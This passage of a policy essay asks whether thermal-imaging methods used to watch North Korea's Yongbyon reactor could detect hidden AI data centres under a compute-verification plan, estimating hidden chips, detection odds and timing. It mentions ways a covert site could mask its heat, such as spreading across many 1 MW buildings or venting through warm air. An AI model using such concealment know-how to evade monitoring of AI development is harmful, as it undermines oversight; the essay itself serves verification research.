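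If 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, that would be about 300,000 chips, giving off roughly 300 MW of heat. They would be hard to miss in one building, but if they were spread across 300 buildings of 1 MW each, the chillers would look like those of hospitals. The plan can tolerate some hidden chips because it assumes they would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave their owner a decisive advantage.

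Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is a reason to doubt the 98.5 per cent, though the two figures measure different things. Some smuggled chips probably sit in large, known data centres where inspectors would find them. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

### Should the method transfer?

One reason to think the method could work on hidden AI computing is that computing always produces heat. North Korea could insulate a reactor building, but it still had to send the reactor's heat to the river. A data centre also has to release its heat somewhere, and every way of hiding that heat costs money and leaves other evidence, such as a shaft or a power cable.

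A hidden computing site must give off heat, but that doesn't make it easy to find. At Yongbyon, analysts know which pipe to look at, and no other source nearby puts 20 MW into the water. In a search, a site giving off the same amount of heat would be one of thousands of such sources, and its heat would leave in warm air, which thermal satellites can barely detect. Even at a known site, the cooling equipment can mislead. Yongbyon's older enrichment plant lost all its visible cooling units in 2021, but the IAEA judged that it went on operating.

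Analysts have learned at Yongbyon to compare each image with earlier ones and to look for signs that depend on different physical effects. These habits should carry over to declared data centres. Nobody can check the analysts' judgements inside Yongbyon, but thousands of data centres have operators who know their own load. A government could ask some of these operators to help measure how often judgements based on thermal images are wrong, which could make the method more reliable than it is at Yongbyon.

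Monitors would have less time to catch a hidden AI site than a restarted reactor, which counts against using the method there. The 5 MWe reactor makes at most about 1.6 kg of plutonium in three months, and the operators must unload and reprocess the fuel before they can use that plutonium in a weapon, so monitors who notice a restart late have usually lost little. An AI developer could finish a whole training run in three months, then copy the model elsewhere and switch the building off. Heat appears only once the computers are running, so monitors who relied on it would start late. They would have more time if they looked for the site during the months of construction beforehand.

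Chip records have gaps, and heat may be most useful to monitors there. Suppose customs papers suggest that a shipment of AI chips went to a particular warehouse, and monitors put the chance of a hidden data centre there at 20 per cent. A positive result from the test used earlier, with 90 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms, would raise that to about 82 per cent, which is probably enough to justify asking for an inspection.
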